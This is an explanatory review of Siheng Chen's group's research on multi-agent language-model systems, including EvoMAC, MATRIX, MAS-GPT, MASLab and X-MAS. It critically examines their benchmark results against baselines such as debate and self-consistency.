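# Siheng Chen's Research on Building and Training Multi-Agent Systems of Language Models

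## Before 2025: language-model agents working in teams, and the group's first systems

Siheng Chen is an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. His group builds programs in which several language models, or several copies of one, work on a task together, and it studies when such a team does better than a single model. Chen earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016, then worked on self-driving cars at Uber and as a research scientist at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. His own web page lists his interests as graph machine learning, multi-agent learning, collaborative perception and federated learning. The graph work deals with data structured as a network, such as social ties. In collaborative perception, vehicles share what their sensors detect, so a car can locate a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors by a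 truck. Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stays with its many owners.

These all concern collective intelligence, which Chen called "group intelligence" on his university page around 2021. He represented how agents should collaborate as a graph that an algorithm could learn. Language models came later, as another kind of agent. The two areas overlap in one of the early 2024 driving papers listed on dblp's *Siheng Chen* page, which presents a system where language-model agents jointly edit simulated traffic scenes.

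### Debate, and the cheap alternative

In this line of work, an agent is a language model with a role, a prompt and sometimes tools, whose output feeds a larger task. A multi-agent system is a program in which several agents work on one task and pass text to each other. The backend model is the language model that generates the agents' output when the system runs. All the agents can use the same backend model, so "three agents" often means three prompts to one model.

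*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested models on arithmetic problems such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. Suppose three agents receive this problem. The first multiplies before it adds and gets 246, which is correct. The second does the same but miscalculates 3 × 27 as 71 and gets 256. The third works from left to right and gets 15,228. The program then pastes the other two answers, with their working, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. If this works, the second and third agents follow the correct derivation and all three return 246.

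That makes six model calls, three for the first answers and three for the revisions, compared with one for a single model. Each further round adds three. The revision prompts are also longer because they include the other agents' text. Nothing in the procedure identifies 246 as the correct answer, so the group can settle on a wrong one. Du and colleagues found that their models tended to agree with each other too readily, and got better results from prompts that made them slower to change their answers.

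Later papers call this method LLM-Debate. With three agents and two rounds on a ChatGPT model of the time, it solved 81.8% of the sums, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that never saw each other's work. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, with overlapping error margins. Debate also made twice as many model calls as a vote among three agents.

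Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used a simple vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled many reasoned answers from one model, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common answer. They expected correct derivations to agree with each other more often than mistaken ones. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The accuracy of UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

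Self-consistency needs no roles or conversation, and all the samples can run at once. Its main limit is that a program can only count answers that match exactly, which rules out essays and most software. But for questions with one short answer, there is little reason to use a multi-agent system that can't beat a vote using the same amount of compute.

### Designing a team by hand or by search

By 2024 there were two established ways to build multi-agent systems more elaborate than a debate. In the older one, a person splits the task into steps, writes a prompt for each role and decides which agent passes text to which. MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, use this approach for software development, while AgentVerse, from the same year, is intended for a wider range of tasks. The main drawback is the repeated labour of writing new workflows, since one that suits programming may be useless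 for questions about a long document.

In the newer approach, a search program designs the system by trying many candidates and keeping what works. GPTSwarm (2024) treats the system as a graph. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) explains that each node is one operation, such as a model call with a prompt, and that the search tunes both the prompts and the connections between nodes.

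The search ends, as *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* points out, in one fixed graph for every query.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the program chooses connections. Each connection starts with a 50% chance of staying. The program samples a graph by deciding at random whether to keep each connection, runs that version of the system on training questions, scores the answers right or wrong, and shifts the probabilities towards the connections that did well. In a later comparison, *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026), each iteration required running 20 sampled graphs, each a whole multi-agent system. The benefit seems modest, since *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that the search did more to thin out a fully connected graph, which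 reduces the computation needed to run the system, than to raise its accuracy.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) searched over code instead. A strong model, the "meta agent", reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, writes a new system as a Python function, checks twice that the idea is new and tests it on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent can try up to five times to fix it. The design is then added to the archive and the process repeats. With GPT-3.5 as the backend model, the search found a system that scored 53.4% on multilingual maths problems, compared with 39.0% for LLM-Debate, the best hand-designed system. On graduate-level science questions, the lead was within the error margins. A run cost about $500 on visual puzzles and about $300 in the other domains, mostly for testing candidates.

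The same experiments compared LLM-Debate with self-consistency using five samples. Debate scored clearly higher on maths (39.0% to 28.2%) but lower on reading comprehension (60.6 to 64.4). On the other two benchmarks, the two methods were within a point of each other.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also represents workflows as code but searches for them differently. It builds a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. In each round, it picks a promising workflow, has Claude 3.5 Sonnet change it, runs the new version five times on validation data, and records whether the change helped so that later rounds can avoid the same mistake. After at most 20 rounds, it keeps the best workflow. With GPT-4o-mini as the backend model, the resulting workflows averaged 80.3% over six benchmarks, against 76.0% for self-consistency with five samples and 72.8% for a single call. There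 was little room to improve on GSM8K, where both simpler methods already scored 92.7% and AFlow's workflows scored 93.5%. ADAS averaged 67.2%, below the single call, though methods rarely perform at their best when competing researchers rerun them.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search cost about $44. That is far less than ADAS cost, even allowing for different models and prices, but each new kind of task still requires a new search. The group later developed MAS-GPT to address this cost. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists it among the methods that train a model to write a system for each query.

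### EvoMAC: redesigning the team during the task

In October 2024, the group introduced EvoMAC, which changes the team separately for each task while the team works, rather than searching for a team beforehand. In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2024) built it for software because a computer can run the product and report what fails, which is more reliable feedback than another model's opinion.

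An organiser agent reads the requirements, splits them into a few subtasks and notes how they depend on each other. Each subtask goes to one coding agent, and the agents write their parts in order of dependency. A second organiser assembles a testing team in the same way. Its agents write unit tests, small programs that check whether a given input produces the expected result. The computer runs the code against these tests and keeps a log.

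The paper calls the next step "textual backpropagation". A "gradient agent" reads the log, the code and the tests, and first decides whether a test is wrong. If the code is at fault, the agent names the file and function, describes the problem, and identifies which subtasks are complete and which are missing. An "updating agent" uses this analysis to revise the team. It removes agents whose subtasks are complete, writes suggested fixes into the prompts of the agents at fault, adds agents for missing subtasks, and changes the order of work. The new team then writes code again, and the cycle repeats.

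If Aₖ is the coding team in round k and Lₖ is the log of its tests, the next team is Aₖ₊₁ = U(Aₖ, G(Aₖ, Lₖ)), where G is the gradient agent and U is the updating agent. The name is only an analogy to the training of neural networks, with prompts in place of weights. G and U are prompts to a language model, the method computes no derivatives, and the backend model never changes. The scheme assumes that a correct test is much easier to write than correct code, which is surely true for a missing button on a web page but less obvious for the rules of a game.

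Existing benchmarks mostly covered single functions or bug fixes, so the paper introduced rSDE-Bench. Its tasks are to write 53 programs (45 websites and 8 games), with 616 requirements and a test for each requirement. One task is to write the puzzle game Sokoban, with arrow-key controls, set starting positions and a log entry after every move. The score is the share of tests that the finished program passes. Two engineers also checked the software from four systems by hand, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.99 with the automatic score. For two older automatic measures, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.30.

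All the systems below ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the figures are percentages. HumanEval is an older set of 164 short Python functions, and MapCoder is another hand-built team of agents.

| System | Websites, basic | Websites, advanced | Games, basic | Games, advanced | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.9 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 30.1 | 88.4 |
| MetaGPT | 15.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 88.4 |
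| AgentVerse | 15.4 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 16.1 | 90.9 |
| MapCoder | 34.7 | 14.6 | 29.7 | 7.5 | 90.9 |
| ChatDev | 62.7 | 43.5 | 53.6 | 32.3 | 70.7 |
| EvoMAC | 89.4 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 51.6 | 94.5 |

The paper's headline gains, such as 34.8 points on basic game requirements and 6.1 on HumanEval, are measured against the single agent. Against the best competitor in each category, these two gains are 23.9 and 3.7 points. EvoMAC still leads by about 19 points or more in every rSDE-Bench category. The game results are noisy because there are only 46 basic and 31 advanced tests, and the single agent's basic score has a margin of error of 15.5 points. The comparison uses the same backend model throughout but does not equalize the number of model calls, and EvoMAC makes many of them in its repeated rounds.

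Three of the four hand-built teams scored far below a single agent on websites, so using a team was not an advantage in itself. The paper's ablations, in which Hu and colleagues removed one component at a time, suggest that most of EvoMAC's improvement came from running the code and repairing it, and a smaller share from having more agents. On basic website requirements, a single coding agent scored 63.7%, a team without the feedback loop 67.5%, one coder and one tester with the loop 80.8%, and the full system 90.8%. When a model's critique replaced the actual test runs, the full system's score dropped to 78.1%.

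### MATRIX: one model in every role

Eight months before EvoMAC, the group used simulated agents to make a single model's answers less harmful. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called MATRIX. A monopolylogue is a play in which one performer takes every part, as one language model does in MATRIX.

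Suppose a user asks how to get through a neighbour's front door without a key. The model drafts an answer, then creates a few roles to simulate what would happen if the user followed it. One role plays the user and carries out the draft step by step. Another might play the neighbour, and the door is an object whose state can change. The same model also acts as a "social modulator", which rejects impossible actions, decides which roles learn of which events and notes the harm each action could do. After at most 12 interactions, the modulator summarises the consequences, and the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its draft.

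Simulating a scene for every request is slow, so the group generated revised answers in advance and used them for supervised fine-tuning (further training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs). The training data drew on 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful examples from a public dataset, plus text from the simulations. The tuned model answers directly, at its original speed.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, critiques from such scenes work at least as well as the fixed critiques of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model revises its answers against written principles. One assumption is that a scene's critiques together do at least as well as any single one. This assumes a good part of what one would want to find out, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

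GPT-4 did most of the judging. It compared pairs of answers to 100 questions from each of four datasets, mostly harmful requests, and saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. The tuned 30-billion-parameter model won 58–74% of comparisons against GPT-3.5-Turbo, depending on the dataset, and lost 21–33%. RLCD, the closest rival training method, nearly tied on one dataset, winning 41% of comparisons and losing 44%. The score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, stayed at 6.99 after the training.

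The paper's boldest claim, that a 13-billion-parameter model "exceeds GPT-4 in aligning with human values", is based on 875 ratings by volunteers. They compared the two models on only one of the four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, which consists of harmful instructions. The ratings are good evidence that people preferred the smaller model's responses to these instructions in early 2024, but they provide little evidence about human values in general.

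Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, enlarged the simulation to 1,000 agents, with profiles from real accounts on X, and used a model to turn the resulting scenes into pairs of instructions and answers for training (MATRIX-Gen). After training on 20,000 of these pairs, Llama-3-8B beat Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained on more than 10 million examples, on two chat benchmarks. However, the model that wrote the pairs had already been through alignment training, and the pairs presumably transferred some of its effects to Llama-3-8B.

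## March 2025: MAS-GPT, a model trained to write multi-agent systems

ADAS and AFlow need a new search for each new kind of task, and EvoMAC rebuilds its team over several rounds while it works. In *MAS-GPT*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 32-billion-parameter model to read a query and write, in a single call, a program for a multi-agent system to answer it. A separate backend model drives the agents when the program runs. Chen and Jing Shao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory are the paper's corresponding authors.

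### A team written as a Python function

Each generated system has a function called `forward`, which takes the query and returns the final answer. An agent's prompt is a variable, and the agent acts when the program sends that prompt to the backend model. Agents communicate by joined strings: the program pastes one agent's output into the next agent's prompt. A team of a solver, a critic and an editor takes only a few lines:

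```python
def forward(query):
    solver = f"Solve this problem step by step: {query}"
    draft = call_llm(solver)

    critic = f"Problem: {query} Draft: {draft} List any mistakes."
    critique = call_llm(critic)

    editor = f"Problem: {query} Draft: {draft} Critique: {critique} Write the final answer."
    return call_llm(editor)
```

Python replaces each name in curly brackets with its value, so the critic receives the problem and the draft, and the editor receives both plus the critique. Debate and self-consistency fit the same format, as do most hand-built teams, because people already implement them as code. A generated system can also contain loops, and it can run other programs, which matters for the results.

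MAS-GPT writes a short rationale before the code, describing the query's subject and difficulty and the kind of team it needs. For a multiple-choice question on probability, it wrote a system with five agents that each solve the question with a different focus, such as independence or mutually exclusive events. A sixth agent reads their answers and decides on the final answer.

### From 40 designs to 11,442 training examples

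Hardly any data existed that paired queries with suitable multi-agent systems, so Ye and colleagues had to create it. They collected questions with checkable answers from seven public datasets. The appendix lists 12,222 questions; 60% come from three maths datasets, and only 374 are programming tasks. They also wrote more than 40 base systems in the `forward` format, some based on published methods and others of their own design.

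They then ran every question through every base system, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the backend model, and scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. For 12,222 questions and 40 systems, that comes to about 489,000 runs, most of which involved several model calls.

Often several systems answer the same question correctly. If two similar questions came with very different systems in the training data, the model would have no clear pattern to learn. Ye and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into groups of similar ones and chose one system for each group. If sᵢⱼ is the score of system j on question i, the choice for a group S is

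best(S) = argmaxⱼ Σᵢ sᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the questions in S, and argmax picks the system with the largest sum. Suppose a group has three questions and there are three candidate systems:

| | Majority vote | Debate | Write and run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The coding system wins and is matched with all three questions, including question 3, which it got wrong and the vote got right. It is unclear whether question 3 then stays in the training set, because the paper describes both keeping only pairs with a correct answer and assigning the winner to every question in the group. The final training set has 780 fewer pairs than there were questions, so the failures may have been dropped.

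The last step adapts the chosen system to the individual question, because a mismatch, such as a biology expert on a team answering a physics question, could confuse the model in training. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the system's code and asked it to make the agents' prompts more relevant, leave the structure mostly unchanged, and write the rationale. They then ran the new version on the question and kept it only if it scored at least as well as the base system. Otherwise they kept the base system, and GPT-4o wrote a rationale for that.

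This check is weak because, if the base system had already answered correctly, the new version only had to get the same single question right. That filters out broken programs but doesn't test whether the rewriting improved anything. GPT-4o also wrote the rationale after the system, as a justification, although the training examples put it before the code, where it looks like a plan.

The result was 11,442 pairs containing 7,580 distinct systems. Given GPT-4o's instructions, many of these are presumably base designs with new prompts. Ye and colleagues used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model made for programming. MAS-GPT learned by imitating these examples, without feedback from running the systems it wrote.

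### The main results, and the part due to arithmetic

The main experiment compared MAS-GPT with ten baselines on eight benchmarks, with Llama-3-70B as the backend model throughout. Self-consistency had the second-best average. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which uses percentage points.

| Benchmark | Single call | Self-consistency | MAS-GPT | Lead over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
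| MATH (competition maths) | 50.55 | 61.59 | 68.65 | 7.06 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 92.38 | 94.99 | 93.39 | −1.60 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 45.80 | 47.20 | 62.40 | 15.20 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 79.01 | 77.78 | 80.25 | 2.47 |
| HumanEval+ (the same, with more tests) | 75.78 | 75.78 | 78.88 | 3.10 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.37 | 78.18 | 78.38 | 0.20 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.68 | 37.15 | 37.62 | 0.47 |
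| SciBench (university science problems) | 21.05 | 20.00 | 24.21 | 4.21 |
| Average | 59.83 | 61.58 | 65.47 | 3.89 |

MAS-GPT had the best score on six of the eight benchmarks, but GSM-Hard accounts for about half of its average lead over self-consistency (1.90 of 3.89 points). Without GSM-Hard, the lead is 2.27 points. GSM-Hard, MATH and SciBench, which all involve a lot of calculation, together account for 85% of the full lead.

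A likely reason is that some generated systems run Python. The appendix shows one that MAS-GPT wrote for a SciBench question about an electric dipole, a pair of opposite charges a small distance apart. Two agents write programs to calculate the answer, the system runs the programs, and two more model calls turn the output into solutions. Two other agents answer directly, and a last one compares all four solutions. The system makes at least seven model calls for a question that only requires multiplying the charge by the distance, but running the multiplication in Python avoids arithmetic mistakes.

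A plain model call, self-consistency and debate all leave the arithmetic to the language model. None of the ten baselines is a single agent that writes and runs Python code, which would have been the natural control. Without it, one can't tell how much of the gain on calculation problems comes from using multiple agents and how much from running code. The paper also doesn't report how many of the generated systems run code. The appendix lists 319 GSM-Hard questions among the training data, but the main text leaves them out of its description of the training set.

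The results with other backend models partly fit this explanation. With Qwen2.5-72B, MAS-GPT averaged 74.46% on five of the benchmarks, against 74.33% for DyLAN, which selects the most useful agents as it runs, and 73.88% for self-consistency. Of the five, MAS-GPT came first only on GSM-Hard. Without GSM-Hard, MAS-GPT averaged 76.5%, behind DyLAN (77.1%) and self-consistency (77.0%). Qwen2.5-72B also scored 64.91% on GSM-Hard in a single call, far above Llama's 45.80%, so it had less to gain from a calculator.

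The results with GPT-4o-mini support MAS-GPT somewhat better. MAS-GPT averaged 70.50%, against 69.29% for self-consistency and 67.81% for a single call. Without GSM-Hard, it still leads self-consistency by 0.9 points. Much of that lead comes from GPQA, where MAS-GPT scored 42.60% and self-consistency 39.82%. The paper gives no error margins, and a gap of this size on a test of fewer than 450 questions could easily be due to chance.

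Ye and colleagues also present the results as evidence that MAS-GPT generalises. They mark four of the eight benchmarks as out-of-domain, meaning the training data contained no questions of that kind. That label is generous for HumanEval and HumanEval+, since the training data included short Python tasks from MBPP, a similar dataset. SciBench is a better test. MAS-GPT beat the best baseline there by 3.2 points, or 15 questions, though code execution may again explain the difference.

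The paper's appendix lists 500 MATH test questions, but all eleven MATH scores with Llama-3-70B correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 453 (MAS-GPT's 68.65% is 311), so 47 questions appear to be missing. By the same calculation, GPQA and SciBench appear to be missing 20 and 25 questions. The paper doesn't explain the gaps. They would matter if the generated systems crashed on the missing questions, but much less if the cause was unrelated to the method.

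### Four more problems on AIME

The abstract mentions "9 benchmarks and 5 LLMs", but the tests covered 20 of the 45 possible combinations. Two of the five models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, were tested only on the ninth benchmark, AIME 2024, a set of hard problems from an American maths competition. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

With o1-preview, MAS-GPT raised the AIME 2024 score from 53.3% to 66.7%, the 13.3-point gain that the paper highlights. The test has 30 problems, so that is 20 correct answers instead of 16. Self-consistency, a simple vote, got 17. With DeepSeek-R1, a single call solved 24 problems, self-consistency 26 and MAS-GPT 27. MAS-GPT scored highest with both models, which is mildly encouraging, but a lead of one to three problems over self-consistency is weak evidence for what the paper calls "pushing the boundaries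 of LLM reasoning".

Ye and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. It is two pages longer than the March preprint. In the abstract, they still report that MAS-GPT consistently outperforms more than ten baselines. The only substantive change to the abstract is that the code, which they had promised in the preprint, is now public.

### Choosing a design or inventing one

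MAS-GPT could do well by writing a new team for every query, or by recognising the type of query and picking a suitable design from its training data. The ablations help to separate the two. In each, Ye and colleagues changed one step of the data pipeline and trained the model again:

| Training data | MATH | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 68.65 | 78.38 | 37.62 |
| A random correct system for each question | 60.26 | 77.58 | 36.68 |
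| Base systems without adapted prompts | 66.23 | 77.78 | 36.45 |
| No rationale | 64.90 | 75.96 | 37.15 |

Choosing one system per group has by far the largest effect, adding 8.4 points on MATH. The other differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

In the third row, which is the most informative, the training data contained only the 40 or so base systems, so the model mostly learned which of them to use. It still scored 66.23% on MATH, compared with 50.55% for a single call, a gain 87% as large as the full method's. On MMLU and GPQA, neither version was clearly better than a single call. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from choosing a good existing design, and that tailoring the agents to the query adds little. A useful further baseline would have been to apply the best base system for maths to every maths question, with no trained model.

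The paper's examples of generalisation and novelty also resemble designs in the base pool. The system for the dipole question has two coding branches and two direct ones, and the pool contains a design called "2 Code 2 Basic Ensemble". The example of a novel system answers an economics question about two firms setting prices. Five agents answer, five more refine the answers, and a final agent decides. The code pastes all five answers into every refining agent's prompt, although the paper describes five separate pipelines. This makes the system close to a two-round debate with a judge at the end, and the base pool also included debate.

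Training clearly taught the model to write working programs. Without it, Qwen2.5-Coder produced Python that the researchers could extract but mostly couldn't run usefully as a multi-agent system. As the number of training examples grew from 100 to 1,000 and then to the full set, failures generally declined and benchmark scores rose. Scores also generally improved as the size of the trained model increased from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison with the untrained model is weak evidence about that model's ability to design teams, though, because its prompt contained only a brief description of the task. Adding a few worked examples might have fixed many of the failures.

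### What one call costs

Ye and colleagues measured computation by counting the model calls between receiving a query and returning an answer. They counted the call to MAS-GPT as half a call, because the model is about half the size of the 70-billion-parameter backend model. By this count, the three systems printed in the appendix use about 6.5, 7.5 and 11.5 calls. Designing the team accounts for only half a call in each total, and running it accounts for the rest.

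In the paper's plot of accuracy against the number of model calls, MAS-GPT is more accurate than debate, DyLAN, GPTSwarm and AgentVerse, and uses fewer calls. The plot omits self-consistency, the strongest baseline in the main experiment, which would use five calls with five samples. The number of calls also doesn't reflect their length. MAS-GPT writes about 1,060 tokens (word fragments) before any agent starts work, and an agent that compares several solutions has to read all of them.

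The comparison with AFlow has a similar difficulty. Ye and colleagues took a workflow that AFlow had optimised for MATH and found that MAS-GPT beat it on that benchmark by 3.53 points, a good result for a general method against a specialised workflow. The same workflow did worse than a single call on MMLU and HumanEval+, but AFlow's users would normally run a new search for general knowledge or programming, so these scores are weak evidence of how well AFlow works when used as intended.

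The paper also lists AFlow as needing ten calls to a powerful model "per query" to design its workflow. But AFlow reuses that workflow, so the number of design calls per query falls as queries accumulate, while MAS-GPT writes a new system for each query. For thousands of similar questions, a search like AFlow's may well take less compute. MAS-GPT has the advantage when the questions are varied and unpredictable.

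Writing the system in one call also leaves no chance to fix it. *MAS-GPT* describes no step for repairing a program that crashes, and *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that systems generated as code are often fragile or fail to run. Its method, EvoMAS, instead generates structured configurations and improves them by evolutionary search. *MAS²* (2026) uses three agents to generate a system, implement it and correct it as the task proceeds. Both methods are more complex than a single call, but they have a chance to recover from a bad design.

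## May 2025 onwards: MASLab, X-MAS and repeated tests of multi-agent systems

Most of the scores so far come from researchers who tested their own method against others in their own code, and small differences in that code can change which method wins. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. The published programs for MapCoder and EvoMAC prepare the same set of Python tasks in different ways. MapCoder's program also uses a version of HumanEval with example test cases, which its agents can use to check their code. The official code for LLM-Debate needs repairs before it will run and often fails to extract the agents' answers, so anyone who used it with few changes could have mistaken a bug for a weakness of debate.

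To address this problem, the group built MASLab, a shared codebase for running and comparing multi-agent systems. Chen is a corresponding author on the paper, and one of its two lead authors is Rui Ye, who was also first author on *MAS-GPT*, so the group was partly testing its own methods.

### One structure for over 20 methods

Huang and colleagues rewrote over 20 published methods as Python classes with the same structure. A common base class sends requests to the backend model and counts tokens. Each method has an `inference` function that takes a query and returns an answer. Methods that search for a design, such as AFlow, have a second function that runs the search on validation questions. Every method gets the same questions, output limits, tools and scoring.

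They checked each rewrite by comparing its output at every step with that of the official program. For ADAS, the outputs were identical when randomness was set to zero. For AFlow, the paper also gives final scores on MATH of 65.20% for the rewrite and 65.06% for the original.

Some of the rewrites changed the original systems, though. Huang and colleagues wrote new general-purpose versions of AgentVerse and several other systems, reduced MetaGPT to a simple sequence of steps, and had a model combine the final answers in LLM-Debate, which raised its scores. Comparing a rewrite with the original program can't validate the parts they added.

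### The scoring experiment

A rule-based evaluation protocol looks for an answer in an expected format and compares it with the reference answer as text. If the reference is 1/2 and a system ends with "so the probability is one half", a strict rule marks it wrong. A model-based protocol uses a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Huang and colleagues scored the methods on MATH with five protocols, using Llama-3.3-70B as the backend model, and compared the verdicts with human checks:

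| Evaluation protocol | Agreement with human checks |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B extracts the answer, then compares it | 98.59% |
| xVerify, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to judge answers | 98.35% |
| Rules from DyLAN | 65.65% |
| Rules labelled "HF" | 41.65% |
| Rules in the style of the original MATH benchmark | 27.29% |

The percentages fit a sample of 425 answers, so the two model-based protocols differ by one answer. The protocol in the last row does very badly. If about three-quarters of the answers were correct, as the model-based scores suggest, a protocol that marked every answer as wrong would agree with humans about a quarter of the time.

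These errors also change the ranking. AgentVerse scored 79.0% with the two-step model-based protocol and 25.6% with the MATH-style rules. MAV, which has models verify candidate answers, fell from first to tenth under DyLAN's rules, while DyLAN rose from fifth to third. A researcher could therefore produce a large apparent improvement just by telling the last agent how to format its answer. MASLab uses xVerify by default. For programming tasks, it has a model extract the code and then runs the code against test cases.

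### MAS-GPT in the group's own retest

The main comparison covers ten benchmarks in maths, science, general knowledge, medicine and programming. The table gives average accuracy in percent for most of the methods. A chain-of-thought prompt is an instruction to a single model to reason step by step.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Single call, chain-of-thought prompt | 61.1 | 62.6 |
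| Self-consistency | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| LLM-Debate | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| DyLAN | 62.0 | 61.5 |
| AgentVerse | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| AFlow, optimised for maths | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| MAS-GPT | 63.6 | 63.4 |

In the group's own retest, MAS-GPT came first with Llama but third with Qwen, behind self-consistency and debate. This contradicts the claim that it consistently outperforms other methods. The top three methods with Qwen scored within half a point of each other, which is best read as a tie, but tying with self-consistency, a simple vote, is a much weaker result than the original paper suggested.

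With Llama, MAS-GPT's lead over debate again depends on GSM-Hard, where MAS-GPT scored 67.0% and debate scored 53.6%. Without GSM-Hard, debate averages 63.4% and MAS-GPT 63.3%. The chain-of-thought prompt alone also provides almost half of MAS-GPT's gain over a single Llama call.

With Qwen, six of the nine multi-agent systems did worse than a single call to the model. The nine exclude self-consistency, which MASLab also lists as a multi-agent system. Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama may be better at collaborating. A simpler explanation is that Qwen does better on its own, which leaves less room for multi-agent systems to improve its results.

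The comparison doesn't equalise computation. Huang and colleagues did plot accuracy against tokens, but only for methods without tools, so MAS-GPT is missing.

EvoMAC's results depended on the backend model too. On two sets of short Python tasks, EvoMAC ranked first when the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model used to develop EvoMAC, but MapCoder ranked first when they ran on Llama-3.3-70B. Huang and colleagues suspect that EvoMAC's prompts suit GPT-4o-mini better. This is a general problem with hand-written prompts, and it makes results from a single backend model hard to trust.

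### GAIA: tools matter more than teams

Short exam questions may be the wrong place to look for the benefits of a team. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their benchmarks weren't designed for multi-agent systems, and that the codebase still lacks some methods. They therefore also used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants that often require web searches, documents or calculations. With GPT-4.1 as the backend model, the results were:

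| System | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 17.0% | 589 |
| Self-consistency | 17.0% | 4,585 |
| AgentVerse | 19.4% | 7,072 |
| LLM-Debate | 24.9% | 5,402 |
| OWL-Roleplaying (with tools) | 33.9% | 84,586 |
| MASLab-ReAct (with tools) | 46.1% | 31,303 |

Debate solved 13 more tasks than self-consistency while using 18% more tokens, one of the better results for debate at similar token use. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the gap was only 4 tasks.

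The big gains came from the two systems with tools. MASLab-ReAct, the group's own system, was the most accurate and used 37% as many tokens as OWL-Roleplaying. However, MASLab's version of OWL has tighter limits on retries and web use, which may have lowered its score. ReAct was originally a method for a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, so MASLab-ReAct may hardly be a multi-agent system. The comparison includes no other single agent with the same tools, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of teamwork beyond that of the tools.

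Many failures came from tool use or formatting rather than reasoning. Tool-use errors accounted for 45% of OWL-Roleplaying's failures on GAIA, and wrong final answers for 37%. To recruit agents in AgentVerse, the model must describe a set number of them in an exact format. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors caused 53% of AgentVerse's failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 57% on MATH. Each extra agent adds another chance for such an error.

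### X-MAS: a different model for each role

In all these systems, one backend model drives every agent. If that model is wrong about a fact, the agents will probably all make the same mistake. In *X-MAS*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried heterogeneous systems, in which different models drive different agents.

They first tested 27 models on five functions: answering a question, revising an answer, combining several answers, planning a team's work and judging whether an answer is correct. The tests covered maths, coding, science, medicine and finance, with over 1.7 million evaluations. Within each function, only the tested model varied. When combining answers, for instance, every model received the same three answers in the same order.

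No model was best at everything, and larger models did not always score higher. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 79.2% at revising code, ahead of the 72-billion-parameter version at 77.3%. Ye and colleagues used these results to choose a model for each role in AgentVerse, LLM-Debate, DyLAN and their own prototype, without changing how the agents interact.

Mixed teams drawn from four ordinary chat models beat the best single-model version of the same team on MATH by 3.2 to 8.4 points. The prototype gained the most, rising from 82.0% to 90.4%. Mixing models doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. Of five other combinations that Ye and colleagues chose without using the test results, three were slightly better than the single-model teams, one was slightly worse than the best single-model team, and one scored only 24.8%.

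The gains on AIME 2024, with its 30 competition problems, look far more dramatic. Here the choice was between Qwen-2.5-72B, a chat model, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The table shows the number of problems solved:

| System | Chat model only | Reasoning model only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| LLM-Debate | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| DyLAN | 6 | 12 | 19 |
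| X-MAS prototype | 7 | 0 | 21 |

The two zeros are suspicious because the same reasoning model, working alone in the first part of the study, answered 79.0% of maths questions across six test sets that included AIME 2024. In AgentVerse and the prototype, the mixed team differs from the reasoning-only team only in using the chat model to assign the roles or write the plan. The reasoning model probably failed to produce a usable plan, and the other agents could not make up for it. If so, replacing it in that role is sensible, but the gain is poor evidence that diverse models correct each other's mistakes.

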